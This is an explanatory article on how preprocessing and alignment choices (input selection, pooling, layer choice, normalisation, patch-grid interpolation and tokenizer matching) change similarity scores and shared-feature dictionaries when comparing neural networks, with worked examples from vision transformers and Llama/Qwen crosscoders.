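# How preprocessing and alignment choices change comparisons between neural networks

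## How two networks are compared, and the choices made before the score

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. To compare two networks, researchers feed both the same inputs, record these lists and measure how similar they are. They have used such comparisons to find out whether two networks with the same design but different random starting weights learn the same thing, which layers of one architecture correspond to which layers of another, and how similarly an artificial network and a brain organise images or sounds. Safety researchers now use them too. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared language models from different developers to look for differences in behaviour that existing tests might miss.

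An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one position of one input. A position is a unit of the input, such as a token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text or a square patch in an image. Anyone comparing the activations of two networks must first decide which inputs to use, which positions in the two networks correspond, which layers to read and how to scale the numbers. These decisions, called alignment choices, settle which parts of the two networks' activations correspond and in what form they enter the comparison. "Alignment" here does not refer to the effort to make AI systems safe.

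Papers often leave these choices to an appendix or omit them. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, studied two such choices: which inputs to include and how to group them. They write that every comparison requires both decisions, that no convention settles either one, and that researchers almost never report them.

### Why the numbers do not line up

Suppose a layer of network A has 768 units and a layer of network B has 1,024, so each activation is a list of 768 numbers in A and 1,024 in B. The fifth number in A's list doesn't correspond to any particular number in B's, and any one-to-one pairing would leave at least 256 of B's numbers unmatched.

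Even when two layers have the same width, their units cannot be matched by position, because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connecting weights does not change what the network computes. More generally, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a layer's activations X feed a fully connected layer with weights W, multiplying X by any invertible matrix M and W by the inverse of M changes nothing downstream, because (XM)(M⁻¹W) = XW. Two networks can therefore compute the same function while representing information along different axes.

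Both networks are given the same inputs. A's activations form a matrix X with one row per input and one column per unit, and B's form a matrix Y. Row 17 of X and row 17 of Y come from the same input, so the rows correspond even though the columns do not. All the methods below rely on this correspondence. Some reduce the comparison to a single similarity score, while others break the activations into features and identify which ones both networks have. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, also distinguish between comparing whole representations and comparing neurons or features. They favour the latter for interpretability, since two networks may share particular features even when their representations differ as a whole.

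### Similarity scores

Because the two networks have no shared axes, researchers describe how the inputs relate to one another within each network, then compare the two descriptions.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced as a way to compare networks, describes those relations by inner products. First subtract from each column its mean over the inputs. The product XXᵀ is then a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of the activations for inputs i and j. Linear CKA measures how well this table agrees with the corresponding table YYᵀ:

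CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables, although it looks like a comparison of columns. This identity lets the formula work when X and Y have different widths. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Inner products grow with the length of the activations, so inputs with large activations have a large effect on the score.

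Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience and uses distances. For each network one computes the distance d between every pair of inputs, which gives N(N−1)/2 distances for N inputs, and then correlates the two lists, usually with Spearman's rank correlation ρ:

RSA(X, Y) = ρ(d(xᵢ, xⱼ), d(yᵢ, yⱼ)), over all pairs i < j

When RSA uses a rank correlation, only the order of the distances affects the score. Unlike linear CKA, RSA does not specify which distance or correlation to use, so two papers that both report RSA may have computed different things.

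Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most pairs. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in network A, Nᴬ(i), and its k nearest in network B, Nᴮ(i), and average the share that the two sets have in common:

overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

With k = 10, an input whose two neighbour sets share three members contributes 0.3. According to Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, CKA responds to the global geometry of the inputs and RSA to the ranking of their distances, while the overlap depends only on which inputs are nearest neighbours. All three measures need a null baseline because chance agreement is not always zero. The baseline is the score a measure gives when an analyst pairs the two networks' inputs at random.

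Different measures can disagree, so the choice of measure can affect what a paper reports. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks grow more alike as they become more capable, even when one learns from images and the other from text. They first used CKA and found only a very weak trend. They then switched to nearest-neighbour overlap, arguing that CKA is too strict because it may not be critical how similarly a network represents two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The argument is reasonable, but it came after the disappointing result. They also published results showing that the trend became clearer as they restricted CKA to fewer neighbours, so readers can see how much the claim depends on the measure.

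### Dictionaries of features

A similarity score of 0.6 doesn't show what the two networks have in common. Dictionary methods are meant to identify this. They rest on the hypotheses that a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that it represents more concepts than it has units, so the directions overlap and single units mean little.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained the TopK version on models up to OpenAI's GPT-4, with a dictionary of 16 million entries at the largest. For an activation x:

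z = TopK(E(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The encoder E gives every dictionary entry a value for x, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The decoder D then adds up the directions of the remaining entries, each multiplied by its value, and b is a learned offset. Training adjusts E, D and b to bring the rebuilt x̂ close to x. Each dictionary entry is a feature, with a direction (a column of D) and an activation at each position (its value in z). Earlier SAEs achieved sparsity by penalizing the size of the values, which also shrank the values of the active features. TopK sets the number of active features directly.

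To compare two networks this way, one can train a separate SAE on each and match the features afterwards. The alternative is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with one set of features that rebuilds the activations of both networks at once. Lindsey and colleagues, who introduced it at Anthropic, wrote it for any number of layers or models. For two models, with activations xᴬ and xᴮ at the same position, it becomes:

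f = ReLU(Eᴬxᴬ + Eᴮxᴮ + c)

x̂ᴬ = Dᴬf + bᴬ and x̂ᴮ = Dᴮf + bᴮ

loss = ‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Each feature i has one activation fᵢ but two directions, dᵢᴬ in the first model's space and dᵢᴮ in the second's. A crosscoder therefore treats a feature as the same in both models when it is active at the same positions, regardless of its two directions. The method works only if the positions are paired correctly, because if xᴬ comes from one word and xᴮ from another, there is no common activity for a shared feature to capture.

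The lengths of the two directions show where a feature does its work. The relative decoder norm of a feature is

R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means the feature helps rebuild only model A, a value near 0 means it helps rebuild only model B, and a value near 0.5 means the models share it. An exclusive feature is one that an analyst judges to belong to only one model. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model Anthropic had fine-tuned it from, the features fell into three obvious groups. Out of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model. They called the work preliminary, and most of the exclusive features had no immediately clear meaning.

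Exclusive features are harder to separate from shared ones when the two models are not closely related. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen and took the 500 features that leaned furthest towards each model. The mean R was 0.888 for the Llama group and 0.165 for the Qwen group, so even these features kept a measurable direction in the other model. Jiralerspong and Bricken attribute this to the loss, which adds up both models' errors and so favours features that reduce both. Unless the values of R form separate clusters, an analyst has to choose a cut-off, and the number of exclusive features depends on that choice.

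### The steps before the score

*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), divides preprocessing into normalising the activations, matching their widths and flattening them into a matrix. Before that, the analyst has to choose the inputs. The table lists the steps in the order an analyst takes them.

| Step | The choice | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
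| Inputs and grouping | Which inputs enter, and whether a row stands for one input or a whole category | Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images with captions, one pair per row |
| Matching positions | Which position in one network corresponds to which in the other | Enlarging the smaller of two image grids until the sizes agree, an option in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues |
| Dropping tokens | Which positions to leave out | Discarding spoken vowels below a minimum duration, which Khaous and Wisniewski describe as routine |
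| Pooling | Whether to keep every position, select one or average several | Averaging the short time slices of a vowel into one vector, as Khaous and Wisniewski do |
| Layer | Which layer of each network to read | Reading GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through, as Gao and colleagues do |
| Centring and scaling | What to subtract from the activations and what to divide them by | Subtracting each activation's own mean and scaling it to length one, also in Gao and colleagues |
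| Measure | Which score or dictionary method to apply, and with what settings | Nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 10 in Huh and colleagues |

The number and quality of the inputs can both change the result of a comparison. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison of language and vision models with a million captioned images instead of 1,024, and found that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models became much weaker. Finding the same ten neighbours among a million candidates is much harder than finding them among a thousand. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend persists for newer language models as long as the captions are clean and informative enough.

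The inputs can also inflate similarity scores. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment in which two networks with random weights scored higher on RSA and CKA than two networks trained for the same task, because early layers preserve the similarities among the inputs. They also describe a subtler problem that arises when features occur together in the inputs. Faces have both hair and eyes, so a network that uses only the hair and one that uses only the eyes can arrange face photographs in much the same way. When researchers built images in which such features no longer occurred together, the CKA scores dropped drastically.

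Matching positions is easy when two networks divide the input in the same way and harder when they don't. Convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, produce a grid of activations for each picture. An analyst who treats each grid cell as a row needs both grids to have the same height and width, or has to interpolate. Text models divide their input with a tokenizer, a procedure that splits text into tokens. Llama and Qwen use different tokenizers, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had to align stretches of text before training.

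How activations are pooled across tokens limits which features a comparison can find. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), whose title uses "alignment" in the safety sense, trains crosscoders on a base model and a version tuned on human preferences, using only the final token of each prompt. Its results therefore cannot include a feature that is active in the middle of a prompt but no longer active at the final token.

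Researchers have no agreed rule for choosing which layers to compare. Gao and colleagues wanted a layer near the end of the network but not yet specialised for predicting the next token, while Lindsey and colleagues used the middle layer. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) scores every combination of layers for each of 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model and keeps the maximum, because nobody knows in advance which layers will match best. This removes an arbitrary choice but biases the result upward, since the highest of many scores tends to be high even when nothing matches.

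Centring covers two different operations. Kornblith and colleagues subtract each unit's mean over all inputs, which moves every activation by the same vector, while Gao and colleagues subtract each activation's mean over its own units, which moves different activations by different amounts. Scaling also covers different operations. Scaling each activation to length one changes the distances between activations but keeps the angles, while scaling each unit's column to length one changes both. In a crosscoder, if model A's activations are ten times as long as model B's, A's directions have to be about ten times as long to reconstruct them, and a perfectly shared feature gets R = 10/11, or 0.91. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder across the layers of one model, they normalised each layer separately so that all layers contributed comparably to the loss.

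### What invariance covers

Most of the debate about similarity measures concerns invariance. Let X and Y be the two networks' activations. A measure m is invariant to a group of transformations if applying any of them to either X or Y leaves the score unchanged, so m(X, Y) = m(φ(X), φ′(Y)) for every φ and φ′ in the group. Klabunde and colleagues list six groups from the literature: reordering the units, rotating or reflecting the activations, scaling all activations by one factor, applying any invertible linear map, shifting all activations by one vector, and combining any linear map with a shift.

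A following layer can undo any invertible linear map, which is a reason for a measure to ignore all such maps. However, Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this invariance gives the same score to every full-rank representation once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. They instead chose invariance to rotation and overall scaling, which linear CKA has. A measure that ignores both rotation and the rescaling of individual units would also ignore every invertible linear map, so a measure that ignores rotation but avoids this problem must respond to the scale of individual units. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that unequal scaling, duplicate units and redundant units therefore all change the raw linear CKA score, and that two networks that match exactly under the paper's weaker definition need not score high.

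Even for a better measure, invariance only describes how the score responds to transforming the columns of existing matrices. Admitting other inputs, pairing positions differently or averaging over other tokens changes the rows, and rotating the columns will not turn the old matrix into the new one. Khaous and Wisniewski make this point about the table of relations among inputs, noting that the invariances describe what a measure does with the table after the analyst has chosen the inputs.

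Klabunde and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers took two identical sets of activations, which have a CKA of 1, and shifted the activation of a single input in one copy. The score fell almost to zero. Including or excluding one such input can therefore change the score greatly, and CKA's invariance to rotation does not prevent this.

Centring and scaling are a partial exception, because some of these steps have no effect on certain measures. Subtracting each unit's mean before linear CKA changes nothing, since CKA does so itself. The same subtraction before RSA with cosine distance can change the score a good deal, because cosine distance depends on angles measured from the origin, and the subtraction moves the origin.

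### Common and differential effects

A choice that moves a score does not necessarily change a conclusion. Khaous and Wisniewski, in their study of how speech models represent vowels, split the influence of a choice in two. Suppose an analyst scores several models against the same reference, once under choice c and once under choice c′. The shift for model i is

δᵢ = sᵢ(c′) − sᵢ(c)

The common effect is the mean of these shifts over the models, and it measures how far the choice moves them all together. The differential effect is the variance of the shifts, which measures how far the choice moves the models relative to one another.

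Suppose two models score 0.80 and 0.75. If a new choice adds 0.05 to both, the common effect is 0.05, the differential effect is zero, and the first model still leads by 0.05. If it adds 0.01 to the first and 0.09 to the second, the common effect is still 0.05, but the scores become 0.81 and 0.84, so the second model now leads. The gap between models i and j changes by δᵢ − δⱼ, the difference between their shifts, so any shift they share cancels. Only a differential effect can reorder models, and it does so only when the difference between the shifts favors the lower-scoring model and exceeds the original gap.

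An analyst can therefore ignore the common effect when making a claim about ranking. But a claim about level, such as that two networks are nearly identical or that their similarity passes some threshold, depends on the score itself, and a choice that raises every model's score by 0.05 can make the claim true.

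## Matching image patches: three vision models in one dictionary

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a token, so a layer's activations for one image form a grid. DINOv2, a Meta model trained on unlabeled images, uses patches 14 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image becomes a 16-by-16 grid of 256 tokens. A model with 16-pixel patches turns the same image into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 tokens. No token in one grid covers exactly the same part of the image as a token in the other.

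Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) encountered this mismatch in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, when they trained one dictionary of features on three vision models at once. The models were DINOv2, SigLIP, which Google trained to match images with captions, and a supervised ViT, trained to name the object in a photograph. They found many features that all three models share and some that only DINOv2 has. DINOv2 is also the only model whose tokens they resampled to fit the others' grid.

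### One code for three models

A universal sparse autoencoder gives each model its own encoder and decoder, but all of them use the same numbered list of features. For a model i with activations A⁽ⁱ⁾:

Z = TopK(E⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾))

Â⁽ʲ⁾ = Z D⁽ʲ⁾, for every model j

loss = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Â⁽ʲ⁾‖

At each step, the training program picks one model at random, encodes a batch of its activations into Z, and rebuilds the activations of all three models from that code. It adds up the three errors and updates only the chosen model's encoder and decoder. Each decoder therefore learns to rebuild its own model's activations from that model's codes, while each encoder learns to produce codes that work for all three decoders. For example, if SigLIP's encoder activates feature 3,000 on dog faces, training pushes DINOv2's encoder to do the same.

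In a crosscoder, the two models' encoders add up to a single activation for each feature. Here each encoder produces its own, so an analyst can run an image through all three models and count how often feature 3,000 is active in each. The dictionary had 6,144 features, and Thasarathan and colleagues trained it on the models' final layers using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. (The method has since given weaker results on language models, which a later section covers.)

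Like a crosscoder, the method depends on correctly paired positions. If the code for SigLIP's patch on a dog's ear must reconstruct DINOv2's activation for the grass beside it, the loss penalises a feature that correctly represents the ear.

### Three decisions in an appendix

Two sentences in the paper's appendix describe the steps that make the positions correspond. One concerns the class token, an extra token that belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. Thasarathan and colleagues removed it from DINOv2 and the ViT because SigLIP doesn't have one. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026), which builds world models on top of vision networks, describes discarding the class token as standard practice.

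Removing the class tokens discards information that patch tokens may not capture. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of token, and they describe class-token features as combining information from many patches and being more closely tied to the model's behaviour. In the standard supervised ViT, the classifier uses only the class token, so the final layer's patch tokens do not affect the prediction. DINOv2's training, by contrast, includes predicting masked patch tokens. The dictionary therefore compares patch tokens that had quite different roles in their original models, which could make DINOv2 look distinctive even without resampling. Nobody appears to have measured how much the list of shared features changes when class tokens are kept.

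Thasarathan and colleagues also write in the appendix that they interpolated DINOv2's grid of tokens to match a patch size of 16 pixels. They don't state the kind of interpolation or the size of the input images.

They also standardised each model's activations by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, both computed from 1,000 random training samples. Without this step, the model with the largest activations would contribute most to the summed loss. They write that the step preserves the relationship between the magnitudes and directions of activations, which suggests they used a single mean and standard deviation per model rather than a separate pair for every unit. They don't report any runs without standardisation.

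### What the shared dictionary contained

To test whether codes from one model could rebuild another model's activations, Thasarathan and colleagues used R², the share of the variance in the original activations that the rebuilt ones capture. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. When each model's activations were rebuilt from its own codes, R² was 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for the ViT. It was lower between models but positive for every pair, which they take as evidence of shared features. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) uses Thasarathan and colleagues' method as a baseline and reports an average R² of 0.61 within models and 0.20 between them, which suggests that the overlap is real but modest.

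Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 scores highest because its features are sparser and easier to separate. Interpolation might also have affected the result, but it is hard to guess in which direction. Blending neighbouring tokens removes some of the variation the dictionary has to reconstruct, but it also puts features from several patches into one token, and the dictionary can use only a fixed number of features per token.

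The next measure, firing entropy, shows how evenly a feature's activity is divided among the models. A feature fires in a model when its activation exceeds a threshold τ. If pᵢ is model i's share of all the firings of feature k, then

FEₖ = −(1 / log 3) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The value is 1 when a feature fires equally often in all three models and 0 when it fires in only one. A feature that fires equally often in two models and never in the third gets log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. More than a thousand features were in the peak near 1, and a second group clustered around 0.6, as expected for features shared by two models. Few fell below 0.2 on ImageNet. But on a set of texture photographs, the same dictionary showed a third cluster of features that fired in a single model, so the number of exclusive features depends on the images.

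Entropy compares totals and ignores location. A feature that fired on dogs in one model and equally often on cars in the others would still score 1. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also counted co-firings, the patches on which a feature fires in all three models at once, and divided them by each model's own firings:

CFPₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ = (co-firings of k) / (firings of k in model i)

For about the first hundred features, ranked by their contribution to the reconstruction, the proportion lay between 50% and 80%. Overall it was 0.266 for DINOv2, 0.344 for SigLIP and 0.326 for the ViT, from which they conclude that SigLIP and the ViT share more with each other than with DINOv2. The formula allows another reading. For any one feature the number of co-firings is the same for all three models, so only the denominator can make their proportions differ. A lower value for DINOv2 on a given feature means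 that DINOv2 activates it on more patches. (Each model's ranking also picks out a different set of features, which can move the averages.)

They report that features that often co-fire also matter most for the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63 that rises to 0.89 among features with at least 1,000 co-firings. Some of this correlation comes from how they measure importance. The measure uses a feature's average activation, and a feature that fires often tends to have both a high average and many co-firings.

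Thasarathan and colleagues then trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each model and paired its features one-to-one with those of the universal dictionary. They counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match, and found matches for 23% of the features in SigLIP, 26% in DINOv2 and 38% in the ViT. Random vectors with the same mean and variance produced no matches. The researchers infer that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. But random vectors are an easy baseline, and a comparison of two ordinary autoencoders trained on the same model from different starting weights would have shown how many features fail to match because of the starting weights alone.

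The features that fire only in DINOv2 respond to the geometry of a scene, such as lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted to the left or right, objects at different depths, the corners and top faces of boxes, and the brims of domes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute them to DINOv2's training, which teaches the model to be consistent across different crops of an image and to fill in masked patches. SigLIP also has exclusive features, such as one that fires both on stars and on the written word. All of these are selected examples, given without a count of each model's exclusive features.

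### What interpolation does to a small feature

Suppose the input is 224 pixels wide and the interpolation is bilinear, with the outer edges of the two grids lined up. Each new cell then takes a weighted average of the old patches nearest its centre. If the old patches along one side are numbered 0 to 15, the centre of new cell i falls at

s = (i + ½) · 16/14 − ½

For i = 0 this gives 0.07, so the cell takes 13/14 of its value from patch 0 and 1/14 from patch 1. For i = 3 it gives 3.5, so the cell takes half its value from patch 3 and half from patch 4. In two dimensions, each patch's weight is the product of its horizontal and vertical weights.

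If a feature has the value 1 on a single patch and 0 on its neighbours, the new grid keeps between 25% and 86% of that peak, depending on the patch's position. On the best-placed patches, one new cell takes 13/14 of its value from the patch along each axis, so it holds (13/14)² = 86% of the peak. The worst-placed patches are spread over four cells. Along each axis, one cell takes ½ of its value from the patch and the cell beside it takes 5/14, so the strongest of the four holds ½ × ½ = 25% of the peak and the others hold 18%, 18% and 13%. Averaged over all 256 patches, the strongest cell holds 51% of the peak. Any input size divisible by 112 gives the same range, because the pattern of weights repeats every eight patches.

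These figures describe the feature's strength before TopK selects which features stay active. Up to that point the encoder is linear, apart from constants, so encoding a blend of activations gives the same blend of feature values. TopK can make the loss worse, because a blended token may hold the features of four patches but can have no more active features than before, so a feature at 25% strength may not be selected. The encoder trains on blended tokens and could learn to amplify a weakened feature, but it would amplify it equally everywhere, so the feature would still be about 3.4 times as strong on a well-placed patch as on a badly placed one.

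Larger features lose little of their value. A feature covering a two-by-two block of patches keeps its full value at most positions and never falls below 86%.

The effect on co-firing depends on the threshold. Imagine 256 images that show the same small object, each time on a different patch of DINOv2's grid. SigLIP and the ViT fire once per image, on the cell that contains the object's centre. Without interpolation DINOv2 would do the same and every co-firing proportion would be 1. With it, and ignoring TopK, the counts are:

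| Threshold as a share of the original peak | DINOv2 firings | Co-firings | Proportion for DINOv2 | Proportion for SigLIP and the ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything above 0 | 784 | 256 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 528 | 256 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 352 | 256 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 128 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At a low threshold, the blur adds firings on neighbouring cells, and DINOv2 appears to share the feature least. At a high threshold, half of DINOv2's firings disappear, and the other two models appear to share the feature least. The three models represent the object identically in both cases. Thasarathan and colleagues don't state the threshold τ they used.

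Interpolation can also spread unusual tokens. Some large vision transformers produce a few patch tokens with activations many times as long as the rest, often on plain background, where they seem to store information about the whole image. If such a token has length 10, its neighbours have length 1, and it lies on one of the worst-placed patches, it contributes about 2.5, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.3 to four new cells, while everything else contributes less than 0.9 to each. One unusual token among 256 therefore dominates four among 196. Developers have since added spare tokens called registers to vision transformers to absorb this information. Thasarathan and colleagues cite the work on registers when they introduce DINOv2, so they may have used a version with few such unusual tokens. Nobody seems to have measured what interpolating these tokens does to a shared dictionary.

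### Whether resampling made DINOv2 look different

Thasarathan and colleagues report no run with a different interpolation, and none in which they resampled SigLIP and the ViT instead of DINOv2. The worked example shows that interpolation could have lowered DINOv2's co-firing proportion if the threshold was low, but not how much of the gap between 0.266 and the other two values was due to interpolation.

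The features exclusive to DINOv2 are harder to explain this way. A feature that fires 784 times in DINOv2 and 256 times in each of the other models has a firing entropy of 0.86, while a feature exclusive to one model has an entropy near 0. An exclusive DINOv2 feature has to be inactive in SigLIP and the ViT, and blurring DINOv2's tokens does not make it inactive there. The blur might still have contributed indirectly, if it weakened the models' agreement on small details and training then gave DINOv2 separate features for them. This would affect details such as corners and thin lines, but not tilted scenes or depth.

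Thasarathan and colleagues also generated images to activate a given feature as strongly as possible, and simple patterns such as curves came out much larger for DINOv2 than for the other models. The direction of this difference is consistent with an effect of interpolation, which weakens features one patch wide and spares broader ones, so it would favour larger patterns. DINOv2's training could also favour them.

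Dictionaries trained on one model at a time need no common grid, and they also show large differences between vision models. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) finds consistent differences between the features of DINOv2 and those of CLIP, an OpenAI model that, like SigLIP, learned from captions. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 sparse autoencoders on five vision transformers of the same size. The choice of model explained over 60% of the variance on five of their seven metrics, and over 90% on three. Resampling therefore probably doesn't account for all of DINOv2's distinctiveness.

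Zhu and Luo trained a dictionary with one shared part and a private part for each of three models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT. DINOv2's private features again emphasised geometry and spatial patterns. Their loss compares the models token by token, which requires equal numbers of tokens, but they write that they fed in the final-layer features unaltered and don't explain how they matched the token grids. The study therefore appears to be a closer replication, but it can't show whether the finding holds when the grids are matched differently.

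How distinctive DINOv2 is also depends on the measure. SigLIP, not DINOv2, had the smallest overlap with its independently trained dictionary. Among the thousand features that co-fire most, DINOv2's universal features were the closest to its independent ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.52 for the ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. Thasarathan and colleagues think this may mean DINOv2 has more universal features than the other models, which seems at odds with its low co-firing.

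A second training run could test this directly by keeping DINOv2's grid at its original size and enlarging the other two. This would take little compute, since the first run took about three days on a single graphics processor.

### Other ways to match the grids

Enlarging the smaller grid is an established method. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which looks for individual units that respond alike in different networks, interpolates both activation maps to the larger of the two sizes before correlating them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also brings vision models to a common grid. For the three models here, enlarging the smaller grids would blur SigLIP and the ViT instead of DINOv2. Away from the edges of the image, a one-patch feature in those two models would keep between 32% and 88% of its peak, a slightly smaller loss than interpolating DINOv2 causes.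 If DINOv2 still had the lowest co-firing proportion, interpolating its tokens could not be the reason.

Analysts can avoid interpolating activations by choosing input sizes that give every model the same grid. DINOv2 produces a 14 by 14 grid from a 196-pixel image, as the other models do from a 224-pixel image. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* similarly gives 112-pixel images to an image tokenizer with 8-pixel patches to produce 14 by 14 tokens. Matching the grids this way also puts the patch boundaries in the same places in the picture, which interpolating activations later cannot do. These boundaries matter in early layers at least. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a first-layer feature for L-shaped corners that is active when the corner fits the patch grid and inactive when the same corner is split across patches. The effect may be weaker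 in the final layer, where tokens draw on much more of the image.

The cost is that DINOv2 receives a smaller picture. It also has to interpolate its position embeddings, the vectors that encode where each patch lies, although this happens before the layers run and not to their output. *JLD* (2026), which uses a small DINOv2 to measure how different two images look, gives an idea of how sensitive its features are to input size. When the shorter side of the images grew from 256 to 512 pixels, the correlation used to score the distance fell from 0.762 to 0.722 for final-layer patch features and from 0.784 to 0.656 for those of the first block. Going from 224 to 196 pixels is a much smaller change, and a perceptual score is not a list of shared features, so these numbers only show that input size is not neutral. (It also matters in comparisons between networks and brains, covered later.)

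Another option is to keep the image as it is and change the network's patch size by resizing the weights that turn a patch into a token. *FlexiViT* (2022) points out that doubling the width of both the patch and the weights with bilinear interpolation makes the token's magnitude about four times as large. It offers a resizing rule that keeps the tokens exactly the same when patches grow, as they would from 14 pixels to 16. No one has measured how either way of equalizing the grids would change the features of a shared dictionary.

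Pooling replaces the tokens in a region with their average or maximum, so the grids only have to divide into the same regions. The only number above 1 that divides both 16 and 14 is 2, so the smallest equal regions of whole patches that these models share are quarters of the image. Each quarter holds 64 tokens in DINOv2 and 49 in the others. Averaging would reduce a feature active on a single patch to 1.6% of its peak in DINOv2 and 2.0% in the others, while taking the maximum would keep the peak but lose its location within the quarter. Pooling is better suited to other pairs, such as a 7 by 7 grid and a 14 by 14 grid, which match exactly when each 2 by 2 block of tokens in the larger grid is pooled into one.

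That case arises when researchers compare transformers with convolutional networks, whose final layers usually have coarse grids. Zhu and Luo included ConvNeXt, a convolutional network with a standard final grid of 7 by 7 for a 224-pixel image, and again don't say how they matched its tokens to the transformers'. In a run with ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and a ViT, the private features alone gave an R² of about 0.2 for DINOv2, 0.08 for the ViT and 0.06 for ConvNeXt. By this measure, ConvNeXt was less distinctive than DINOv2. When they added SigLIP, ConvNeXt's private R² rose to 0.21, about level with DINOv2's, so the ranking also depends on which models are included. They did not repeat either run with a different grid-matching method.

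The simplest way to avoid the problem is to compare one vector per image. Interpolation then makes little difference, because after resampling from 16 by 16 to 14 by 14, each original patch's weight in the average is between 4% below and 13% above an equal share. Zhu and Luo averaged over tokens when they tested whether a vector from one model could retrieve the same image in another. With a small trained layer on top, the right image came first 91% of the time for vectors rebuilt by a universal sparse autoencoder and 96% of the time for the original activations. This test shows whether two models identify the same images, but not whether a feature is active in the same place.

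An analyst can represent a whole image by its class token, or by the average or maximum over its patches. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT, using the class token where a model supplied one and the patch average otherwise. For the activations of dictionary features, they took the maximum over patches. Their dictionaries, trained on patches, scored between 0.0004 and 0.106 for monosemanticity, a measure of how alike the images that activate a feature are. They compare this with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 in earlier work that trained dictionaries on whole-image vectors. The gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on patches because the two sets of dictionaries came from different studies.

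## Matching text tokens: Llama and Qwen in one crosscoder

Unlike image patches, which form a regular grid, text tokens vary in length, so two language models' token boundaries can differ at any point in a sentence. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2026) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer may keep whole while another splits it into "dog" and "s". GPT-4's tokenizer splits 1337 into "133" and "7", while some others split it into four single digits.

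Jiralerspong and Bricken had to settle such disagreements before training their crosscoders. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B. For each comparison they used 100 million matched pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web pages and half from conversations with chatbots. Each dictionary had 131,072 features.

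### The matching algorithm

The algorithm moves through both token sequences together and compares their decoded text. Jiralerspong and Bricken illustrate it with the year 1989, which is one token in model A and two tokens, "198" and "9", in model B.

1. Decode the next token in each model. This gives "1989" and "198", which differ.
2. Widen the window whose text is shorter. Model B's window now holds "198" and "9".
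3. Decode again. Both windows now give "1989", so they match.
4. Keep only the activation of the last token in each window, which is "1989" in model A and "9" in model B. Model B's activation for "198" is lost.
5. Move past both windows and start again.

Each window ends at the first token boundary the two tokenizers share. If one tokenizer splits "1337" into "133" and "7" and the other splits it into four single digits, the algorithm pairs "133" with the second "3", then "7" with "7". It discards the activations for "1" and the first "3".

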